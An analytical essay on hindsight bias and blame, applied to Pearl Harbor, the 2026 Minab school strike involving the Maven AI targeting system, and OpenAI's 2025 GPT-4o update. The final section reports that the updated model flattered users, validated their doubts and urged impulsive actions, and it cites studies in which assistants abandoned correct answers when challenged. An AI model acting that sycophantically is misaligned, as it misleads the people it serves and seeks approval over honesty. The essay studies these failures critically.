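The US Navy also lost track of the Japanese carriers. It tracked warships by their radio call signs, which the Japanese usually changed about every six months. On 1 December they changed them after only a month. The next day the fleet's intelligence officer told Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, that he had no reliable information on four carriers. They could have been crossing the ocean in radio silence or sitting in a home port with little reason to transmit. The navy's intelligence office believed that most of the carriers were in home waters, and Kimmel accepted that these four probably were too.

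In the first week of December, Japanese diplomats in Washington, London, Hong Kong, Singapore, Manila and other cities began destroying their codes and papers. Nearly all the military experts who later testified thought this meant war. But it did not show where the war would start, and a government about to invade British or Dutch territory might burn its papers in American cities as a precaution. Kimmel received reports of this destruction four times between 3 and 6 December and testified that he did not consider them vitally important.

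Washington's own warning directed attention away from Hawaii. On 27 November the chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark, sent Kimmel a dispatch that was "to be considered a war warning". The text, reprinted in the Hewitt Inquiry's *The War Warning of November 27th*, predicted an aggressive move within days and gave the likely targets as the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo. Japan attacked all of these places in December. So the reports that distracted Kimmel from Hawaii were mostly accurate, which made them harder to discount than false ones.

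### Why Betts thought such failures inevitable

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) turned this into a general argument. He wrote that no reorganisation can prevent failures of strategic intelligence, because the evidence is ambiguous, the people judging it are ambivalent, and reforms decay once the shock that prompted them has faded. In most of the major failures he considered, analysts had noticed the relevant data, but leaders often dismissed correct estimates.

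Each of the usual remedies has drawbacks. Betts objects that always acting on the worst case is extremely expensive and may provoke the enemy to strike first, and that commanders stop believing a warning they hear every week. Colleagues also soon discount a devil's advocate, an official whose job is to argue against the prevailing view, because they know someone was bound to object. Multiple advocacy, in which rival agencies put their cases directly to the leader, takes up time the leader does not have, and the leader may simply pick the most welcome of several respectable opinions.

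Merging the agencies would have brought the scattered signals of 1941 together. Congress did this in 1947 when it created the CIA. But a merger also removes rivals who might have caught a mistake. Penalties for wrong predictions encourage analysts to hedge. Training leaders to question their preconceptions takes time, and they need some preconceptions to sort the reports at all.

If Betts is right, being surprised does not prove that anyone was incompetent, but some surprises may still have been avoidable. Similarly, a large country will have fatal road accidents every year whatever it does, but some will still be the fault of drunk drivers. Betts's argument is also less comforting to people in charge than its title suggests, because he attributes the major failures mainly to leaders' psychology and regards intelligence failure as inseparable from policy failure.

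### How much hindsight distorts

Wohlstetter remarked, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff quoted her in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted in 2003), which tested the idea by experiment. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students estimated how probable each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes, different for each group, as what had really happened, so three of the four read a false outcome.

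Students who were not told an outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21.3 per cent among students not told an outcome and 38.4 per cent among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, people who had been told an outcome rated it as more probable than people who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

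The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence in the passage said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, one set of students rated its relevance at 5.78 if they believed the British had won and 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had. Believing the British had won made the sentence seem more like what Wohlstetter called a signal and less like noise.

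In a second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome and then had to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that outcome were 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other, uninformed students had answered, and those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points too high. An investigator who asks what a commander should have expected has much the same task.

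Later results are mixed. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons produced a small effect of 0.12. FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists another failed replication, from 2024. Its reported result matches the Brazilian one almost word for word, and both projects also examined depressive symptoms, so they may be the same study.

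Research reviews suggest that hindsight bias is real but modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7 to 27 per cent of people, depending on the task. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. A later study led by Hartmut Blank found no difference in how expected scientists rated their results, whether or not they had registered their predictions in advance. According to Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Blank's team concluded that researchers have overestimated how general the bias is.

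A ten-point shift matters most when a danger had seemed remote. If a careful officer would have given an attack a 5 per cent chance beforehand, a reviewer who knows the outcome might say 15 per cent. That triples the probability in Hand's formula and can make a precaution look obligatory when it was not. Fischhoff's students could not undo the effect by trying, so a reviewer is better off relying on what people wrote down before the event.

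### The cost of dismissing alerts

A reviewer with no hindsight bias at all can still go wrong by judging one dismissed warning in isolation. Suppose a team receives 400 alerts in a quarter, of which 2 are real. Checking an alert costs $2,000, and missing a real one costs $10 million. An analyst who dismisses any single alert will be right 99.5 per cent of the time. The costs for the quarter look quite different:

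Checking every alert: 400 × $2,000 = $800,000

Dismissing every alert: 2 × $10,000,000 = $20,000,000

Each dismissal saves a $2,000 check but costs $50,000 in expected harm. After a disaster, the analyst can truthfully say that the alert looked just like 398 false ones. That may well excuse an analyst who followed the team's usual practice, but not the practice itself. When an organisation appeals to hindsight over alerts it did not pursue, as OpenAI did in 2026, the thing to judge is therefore its policy for handling alerts rather than the single dismissal.

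Nobody knows beforehand that exactly two alerts are real, but checking every alert is worthwhile as long as more than 1 in 5,000 is real.

Sometimes, though, dismissing alerts is the right policy. If each check cost $60,000, checking all 400 would cost $24 million, more than the harm it prevented. The team would then need a way to rank the alerts. If it were confident that the real ones were among the 100 most suspicious, checking only those would cost $6 million and be worthwhile.

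Keeping a fleet on full alert wears out its crews and aircraft and interrupts training, and the enemy may simply wait. Blum and Paté-Cornell, in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, revisit Pearl Harbor to model an analyst's choice between warning a decision-maker now and waiting for more information. The better choice depends on the signals, the odds before they arrived, and how fast the crisis is moving. The commanders in Hawaii had a similar choice after the war warning of 27 November, but they could also have maintained a moderate level of readiness for weeks.

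### What the inquiries blamed

In Cohen and Gooch's terms, the commanders' critical task at Pearl Harbor was to be ready for an attack that might come without notice. Wohlstetter and Betts explain why nobody predicted the attack, but the commanders did not have to predict it to be ready for it.

Officials and commanders had warned of a surprise attack in writing long before December. In January 1941 the secretary of the navy wrote to the secretary of war that hostilities might easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened* reprints the passage in which he ranked bombing from the air as the first danger and torpedo aircraft as the second. Kimmel wrote in February that a surprise attack was possible and that he was taking steps to limit the damage. In March the two air commanders in Hawaii, General Martin and Admiral Bellinger, described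 a fast raid that might arrive with no warning from American intelligence. Hindsight cannot have influenced any of these documents, and the March estimate had already allowed for the intelligence failure that was later offered as an excuse.

But no one made sure that the defence was ready. According to the Central Intelligence Group, General Walter Short, the army commander, assumed that the navy was flying long-range patrols. Kimmel assumed that the army had put its radar, anti-aircraft guns and fighters on alert. In Washington, Stark and another admiral thought Kimmel was receiving the decoded Japanese messages, and in more than six months neither found out that he wasn't. A telephone call could have tested most of these assumptions. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to Wohlstetter's book, which lists contingencies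 "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" among the causes of surprise.

The official inquiries disagreed about whom to blame. A presidential commission under Justice Owen Roberts blamed the commanders in Hawaii. It acknowledged shortages of equipment but did not accept them as a reason for failing to use what was available (U.S. Senate, 1942). Army and navy reports released in 1945 put much of the responsibility on Washington. In 1946 eight of the ten members of Congress's joint committee held the Hawaiian commands ultimately responsible for failing to meet the attack with the weapons they had. They also criticised the intelligence and war plans staffs in Washington, and described the failures as "errors of judgment and not derelictions of duty". The other two members called these conclusions "illogical" and the record incomplete.

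Dorn (1995), who reviewed the case for the Pentagon, found that Kimmel and Short had relied on officials in Washington to tell them when an attack was imminent. Those officials had assumed that their war warning was enough and had not checked how the commanders responded to it.

Some of the joint committee's criticism looks like hindsight. The committee thought Kimmel should have found the meaning of the code burning "self-evident", and that someone in Washington should have concluded from the intercepts that Pearl Harbor was a likely target. Wohlstetter's account gives good reasons to doubt both. The committee's case on readiness is much stronger, because it depends on dangers the officers had already written down and weapons they already had.

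### The five questions applied

A judgment of Pearl Harbor should cover at least three things: the failure to foresee when and where the attack would come, the low readiness of the forces there, and the response to the last warnings.

Nobody in the US government appears to have known that Japan would attack Hawaii on 7 December, and probably no easy inquiry would have revealed it. Several important intercepts were still untranslated, including Tokyo's first question about certain defences of the fleet. More linguists would have helped, but they could not have known which message to translate first, and another question about the harbour might have looked as routine as the earlier ones. The patrols are harder to judge. Kimmel had too few aircraft to search every direction every day, but Japanese radio operators had worked out that the American patrols were all to the southwest. The attackers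 came from the north, where a few flights might have found them, or might have missed them on the day of the attack.

The lack of readiness counts as planning error on almost every question. People inside both services had warned of the danger, and each service could have found out what the other was doing with almost no effort. Japan had opened its war with Russia in 1904 by attacking the fleet at Port Arthur, and in November 1940 British carrier aircraft had crippled Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto. Kimmel could not have worked out a date from either precedent, but both were reasons to protect ships in port. Radar, guns and fighters were available, but Short had ordered an alert against sabotage, with his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them.

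Slow reactions then wasted what warning there was. On 6 December an FBI agent was alarmed by a telephone call in which someone in Japan asked a person named Mori in Honolulu about aircraft flights, searchlights and ships. An assistant intelligence officer reported the call to Short that evening, but Short and his intelligence chief suggested that the assistant was "too intelligence conscious". Their mistake was understandable, because the call also included obscure talk of flowers. The next morning's warnings were much plainer. A destroyer attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance more than an hour before the first bombs fell, and radar operators picked up the incoming aircraft over 130 miles away. The officer who took the radar report assumed the aircraft were American bombers due from California. After the raid, army radar tracked the attackers back to the north, but neither service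 used the track to search for the carriers, and Kimmel did not hear of it for two days.

The real uncertainties were therefore the date and hour of the attack, whether Japan would strike Hawaii as well as Southeast Asia, and where the carriers were. Schelling also allows for "some measure of genuine novelty introduced by the enemy", which would include the wooden fins that let Japanese torpedoes run in the shallow harbour. It is also uncertain how many lives a ready defence would have saved. The joint committee doubted that anyone could say what Kimmel and Short would have done even if they had received all the intelligence they claimed Washington had withheld.

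## The Minab school strike, 2026: old intelligence in an AI-assisted campaign

In February 2026, US planners did not know that a building on their target list had become a primary school. Unlike the facts that Japan hid from the commanders at Pearl Harbor, this information was in American files. An American analyst had reportedly noted the change seven years earlier.

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on Saturday, 28 February 2026, a school day in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes that morning at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, a southern town about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian force separate from the regular army, in a building that had once belonged to the base. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40,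 the staff called parents to pick up their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools would close. Missiles hit the school at around 10:45, according to the provincial governor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), before many of the children had left.

The explosions hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed. Just Security identifies the weapon as the Tomahawk, a cruise missile fired by US Navy ships. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, located a video of a Tomahawk striking the naval base next door. No country in the war other than the United States appears to have Tomahawks.

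Foreign journalists could not reach the site, and reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, which some reports treat as the total and others as the number of children, to which they add 14 adults. Iranian authorities also gave a total of at least 175. Airwars, a research group in London, spent months matching names and identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, most of them school staff. It estimates the full toll at between 157 and 168. The Airwars count is probably the most reliable because it is based on identified people.

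### What American files contained

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the naval base inside one compound. In images from 2016, a fence separates them and the school has its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The fence meant that the old description of the site needed checking, although a fence does not prove that a building is a school. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the building had not always been one.

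The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that in 2019 an analyst recorded the changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

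According to The New Arab, three unnamed sources told CNN in July 2026 that the platform for developing targets had carried repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency". The sources said this contributed directly to the strike. The alerts gave the planners a reason to doubt the entry but did not identify the building as a school. The fact that would have settled the doubt was in the other tool.

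Some of these items are better supported than others. Outsiders can check the fence and the Tomahawk against images. The account of the 2019 note comes from unnamed officials, but a US official also told the Associated Press about it, which makes it more credible. Members of Congress also mentioned the note in a 13 July letter to Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They relied on press reports for this, so the letter adds no independent evidence. The claim about expediency comes from CNN's three sources, and nobody has published the alerts.

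Any verdict on Minab is provisional without the findings of the Pentagon's own inquiry, which should be the best evidence. Investigators submitted the inquiry to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

### Maven's part in the campaign

The argument centres on the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Officers can use it to list and rank targets, find the unit best placed to attack each one, and choose the weapons. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said it replaced eight or nine separate systems. Since late 2024 it has also included Anthropic's language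 model Claude, which scans and summarises documents.

US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. By the White House's count, the US military struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Cooper said in March that such tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react."

Maven's part in this strike is much less clear. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. The Minab compound was a fixed site, probably on a list that the US had compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. People would also have reviewed the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for software to compare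 old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has established whether they did.

Klare also calls AI's role in the strike unclear, but cites a preliminary assessment by Central Command that the school went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. This assessment is compatible with Albergotti's account, because an old entry could have come from a list that people made, and Maven could then have ranked it and matched it with a missile. In that case, the software would have helped to act on an error that predated it.

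### Who blamed whom

ProPublica quotes President Trump as saying on 7 March, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". Hegseth, standing beside him, said only that the matter was under investigation. On 11 March The New York Times reported a vaguer answer from Trump, "I don't know about that." In June Trump told reporters that he had not read the Pentagon's report, that "there were missiles flying all over the place", and that he did not think the United States was responsible. These June remarks are the closest anyone came to a fog-of-war defence, and the evidence of the Tomahawks counts heavily against it.

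Many critics suspected that AI was to blame. Kevin Baker recalls in Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* that within days the coverage centred on whether Claude had selected the school. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask about AI in the strikes. The OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, lists the school bombing among the results of Maven's recommendations. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns readers not to take the register's contents as its official view. The entry shows how quickly this explanation spread, but it is not evidence of what caused the strike.

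Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who had missed the changes or failed to enter them. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also attributed the strike to "human error in wartime" and called new technology an unlikely cause. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made the mistake, since it can take in far more information than human reviewers. Whether AI would have avoided the mistake depends on what information it received. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from unchecked assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

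By September the official explanation had reportedly shifted towards the software. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only AI in its headline, but the unreleased review it describes also cited outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. The fullest accessible account is *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's retelling of a Bloomberg investigation. According to the newsletter, some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

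If both statements are accurate, Central Command was relying on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider part of its job. Kimmel and Short made similar assumptions in 1941, when each left part of Hawaii's defence to the other. The officers who adopted Maven could have asked Palantir whether Maven checked the age of its data, or tested Maven on a few sites they knew had changed.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Crootof (2026) argues that the process for choosing targets was at fault, whether or not it included AI. Crootof accepts that AI can magnify old errors and that people tend to defer to a machine's conclusions, but the Pentagon decides where to use the software and what checks to put on it. In a passage introduced by Longreads (2026), Baker similarly traces the danger to a human decision to shorten the "kill chain", the steps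 between detecting something and destroying it.

Blaming AI therefore moves responsibility away from the people who set the pace, kept the old database and cut the staff. Blaming "human error" can do the same if it means blaming junior analysts, one of whom had apparently noticed the school and written it down. Companies can also shift responsibility from AI to humans. Aliran's *The machine and the schoolhouse* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the strike did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The article objects that this kind of language can leave nobody accountable when engineers, contractors, analysts, officers and politicians each contribute a step.

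Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) accused the US military most directly, saying it had not taken all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, which the laws of war require. Sarah Yager, the group's Washington director, said the strike could not "be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The group published this in March and relied on press accounts of the preliminary finding, so it did not yet know about the 2019 note or the bypassed alerts, which both strengthen its case.

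### Could planners have rechecked thousands of targets?

Someone inside appears to have already had the missing fact, which was the first of the five questions. The individual reviewers have a partial excuse, because the note was not in the database they used and, as Albergotti points out, people working from outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. That excuse does not cover the institution, which had left its intelligence tools unconnected, or, if CNN's sources are right, the officials who saw the alerts.

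The second question is whether anyone could have found the fact easily, and for this one building someone clearly could have. The school appeared in Iranian business listings, and an internet search or a recent satellite image might have been enough. But the planners did not know which building to search for, and they might reply that nobody could have rechecked all of the thousands of targets they had to prepare in time.

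Rough arithmetic helps to judge this reply. Suppose rechecking a fixed site takes an hour, enough to compare two satellite images and search for the address. The first day's 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or one eight-hour day for 125 people. The 13,000 targets of the first 38 days average about 342 a day, which would occupy 43 people. Albergotti describes thousands of people gathering intelligence and analysing images for target lists. If each check took ten hours, the same 125 people could have finished the first day's list in ten working days.

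Those people would need the right training, and here the reply is stronger. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of the programme that became Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. A planner in February 2026 could not have fixed that shortage in a week. But earlier decisions had caused it, and Shanahan, who had good reason to sympathise, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

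The planners also did not have to recheck every target. The alerts reportedly marked old intelligence, so staff could have started with those targets. For the reasons given in the Pearl Harbor section, the policy of bypassing alerts deserves more scrutiny than any single dismissal. Because buildings do not move, much of the rechecking could have been finished years before the war, and any target still unchecked could have waited. By July, according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, so the campaign seems to have had plenty of time to strike a doubtful target later.

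Waiting is militarily risky because surprise is greatest in the first hours, and a commander who leaves a missile launcher intact on the first morning may lose a ship to it that afternoon. This is a good argument for hitting launchers, radars and headquarters immediately, with only as much checking as time allows, but the Pentagon has not explained why it would apply to this building.

The shortage of time was therefore largely a choice. The United States and Israel decided when the war would begin, and US leaders decided how many targets to hit on the first day. According to Airwars, the bombing hit more targets in its opening days than any recent US or Israeli campaign had, including the one in Gaza. The Maven software helped make that pace possible by condensing hours or days of planning into minutes, but a person still needed some time to confirm what a building was used for. When preparing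 a strike was slow, the delay gave people a chance to notice mistakes. Once Maven removed the delay, commanders needed either more people to check the targets or fewer targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators now have very little time to review each target, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

### Earlier mistakes and missing safeguards

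Similar failures had happened before. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that none of the databases for validating targets had the embassy's correct location. Checking the age and accuracy of the database entry would have helped both there and in Minab. Crootof also points to a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and to research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm. The database used for the Minab strike had known problems too. In the mid-2010s some of its target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies.

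The military had weakened several of its safeguards against this kind of mistake. After 2022 the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm. Hegseth then cut the office at the centre of that work, which stopped it from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and mosques that US forces must not strike. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, said it was well known that the lists were out of date. According to Erfan, the team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official looked at the Minab site before the strike. Another safeguard, a formal vetting of the intelligence behind each target, was optional. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether anyone carried it out.

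Even a fully staffed office might have missed the school. Its lists were already out of date before the cuts, and an analyst there might have relied on the same database. After the strike, Erfan reports, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. This addition does not prove that it was negligent to operate without the function earlier, but it suggests that an automatic check was feasible and not prohibitively expensive.

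### The review that nobody ordered

The fifth question concerns the response, which was mixed at first and then poor. Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Cooper ordered a type of formal investigation that can lead to disciplinary action, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

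Nobody had ordered the third stage of the assessment by early July, although it almost always follows a noteworthy strike, according to CNN's sources in Egypt Independent's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). In this stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to work out what happened. The sources added that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, so that only a handful of officers could see it.

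A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the incident needed an inquiry independent of any agency involved in the strike. The official attributed the delay after April to failures that went back years and needed further examination. The argument for independence has some merit, since the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the outdated data and was badly placed to judge its own work. Another of CNN's sources replied that both reviews could have gone ahead at once, and that the agency's analysis would have served as evidence without assigning blame.

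The official's explanation also leaves out the most urgent use of the findings. US forces kept striking Iran during the investigation, and commanders choosing the next targets needed to know that database entries could be years out of date and that people had bypassed the alerts. They could have acted on that information before anyone settled who was at fault. Nobody has shown that the delay led to another mistaken strike, but it prolonged the risk of one.

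The public explanation has been even slower. Nearly nine months after the Minab strike, the Defense Department had neither accepted responsibility nor described what went wrong. It did both in less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

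## The flattering GPT-4o update, 2025: a doubt raised before release

In April 2025, the people at OpenAI deciding whether to release a new version of ChatGPT heard their testers' doubts and released it anyway. This differs from Minab, where the analyst's note about the school apparently never reached the people who approved the target.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The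 updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

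### How user feedback produced flattery

OpenAI described the training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of its two public explanations. The company takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

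The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user presents a bad business plan. The primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while user feedback scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 25 per cent of the total, honesty wins:

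Honest answer: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70

Flattering answer: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.60

If feedback makes up 40 per cent, flattery wins:

Honest answer: 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.64

Flattering answer: 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.66

Suppose feedback started at 10 per cent and two changes each added 15 points. An engineer who tested either change alone would have found nothing wrong.

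Before this update, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people vote for the answer they prefer. Engineers kept relying on users' choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

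### What the tests measured

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, and the results "generally looked good". It also A/B tested several candidate versions, giving them to a small share of users and comparing those users' ratings and usage with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, later known as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

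The A/B test was badly suited to catching flattery because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. People who give flattery a thumbs-up in the training data will probably do the same in a test. Adding more users would have made the result more precise without making the test better at detecting flattery, like the million extra observations of the wrong situation in Young's proof. OpenAI also had safety evaluations that could block a release, but these dealt mostly with malicious users.

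The remaining check was the impressions of experienced staff, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI chose to rely on its favourable numbers over these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

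### Two explanations, three days apart

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April. It said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It added that desirable qualities such as supportiveness could have "unintended side effects", and that no single default personality could suit 500 million people. None of this seems to have been false, but it did not mention that anyone had doubted the update before its release.

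In its second explanation, on 2 May, OpenAI disclosed facts that the first had left out. Besides the testers' doubts, it revealed that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and that none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that work part of the release process. The software developer Simon Willison had called the first post "relatively thin". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) wrote that the second reminded him of a good post-mortem for a service outage, and that he thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests overrule the human ones.

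The two accounts differ most on what people knew. The first mainly explains how the behaviour arose, and uncertainty is a plausible excuse for that. Someone who read only that account could not tell whether anyone inside had raised the doubt, which is the first of the five questions.

Even the second account may understate the warning. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. The newspaper places this before the release decision. Both versions could be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results. OpenAI would then have had a more specific warning than "slightly off" before it decided to release the update.

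### A fault researchers had already measured

In 2021, one researcher had described the risk of models that pursue human approval at the expense of everything else, and by 2022 Anthropic had a test for sycophancy. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) gave Google's PaLM models the tasks from that test, which asked for opinions on questions without a correct answer, such as political ones. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions repeated the user's view more often.

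*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, including GPT-4. In one experiment, the assistant answered a factual question and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. In another experiment, users asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, and the assistants were more positive when users said they liked the work or had written it.

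Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though any single feature changed the probability by at most about 6 per cent. The researchers published their code and test questions. So by April 2025 OpenAI could have known from public research that rewarding approval might encourage sycophancy, and could have downloaded a test for it. As Fortune pointed out during the rollback, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users.

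It is less certain that the published tests would have caught HH. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found two behaviours with different origins. Models defer to a claim in the question even before developers train them as assistants, but the tendency to abandon their own answers when challenged mostly appears after that training. A test for one behaviour could miss the other, and neither is quite the same as lavish praise. The test with poems and arguments comes closest to what GPT-4o's users complained about. OpenAI could have run it on both HH and the version already in use and compared the results.

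### Why developers cannot read behaviour off the recipe

The developers' best argument is that they can't calculate how a model will talk the way an engineer can calculate from drawings how a bridge will carry a load. They choose the data and the rewards, and training then adjusts billions of numbers that nobody sets by hand. Changes that are harmless separately can interact, and training for one purpose can alter behaviour that seems unrelated to it. Developers can only find out by training the model and trying it, and no set of trials covers more than a tiny part of what millions of users will ask. Before a failure, the test that would have exposed it is only one of thousands they could run.

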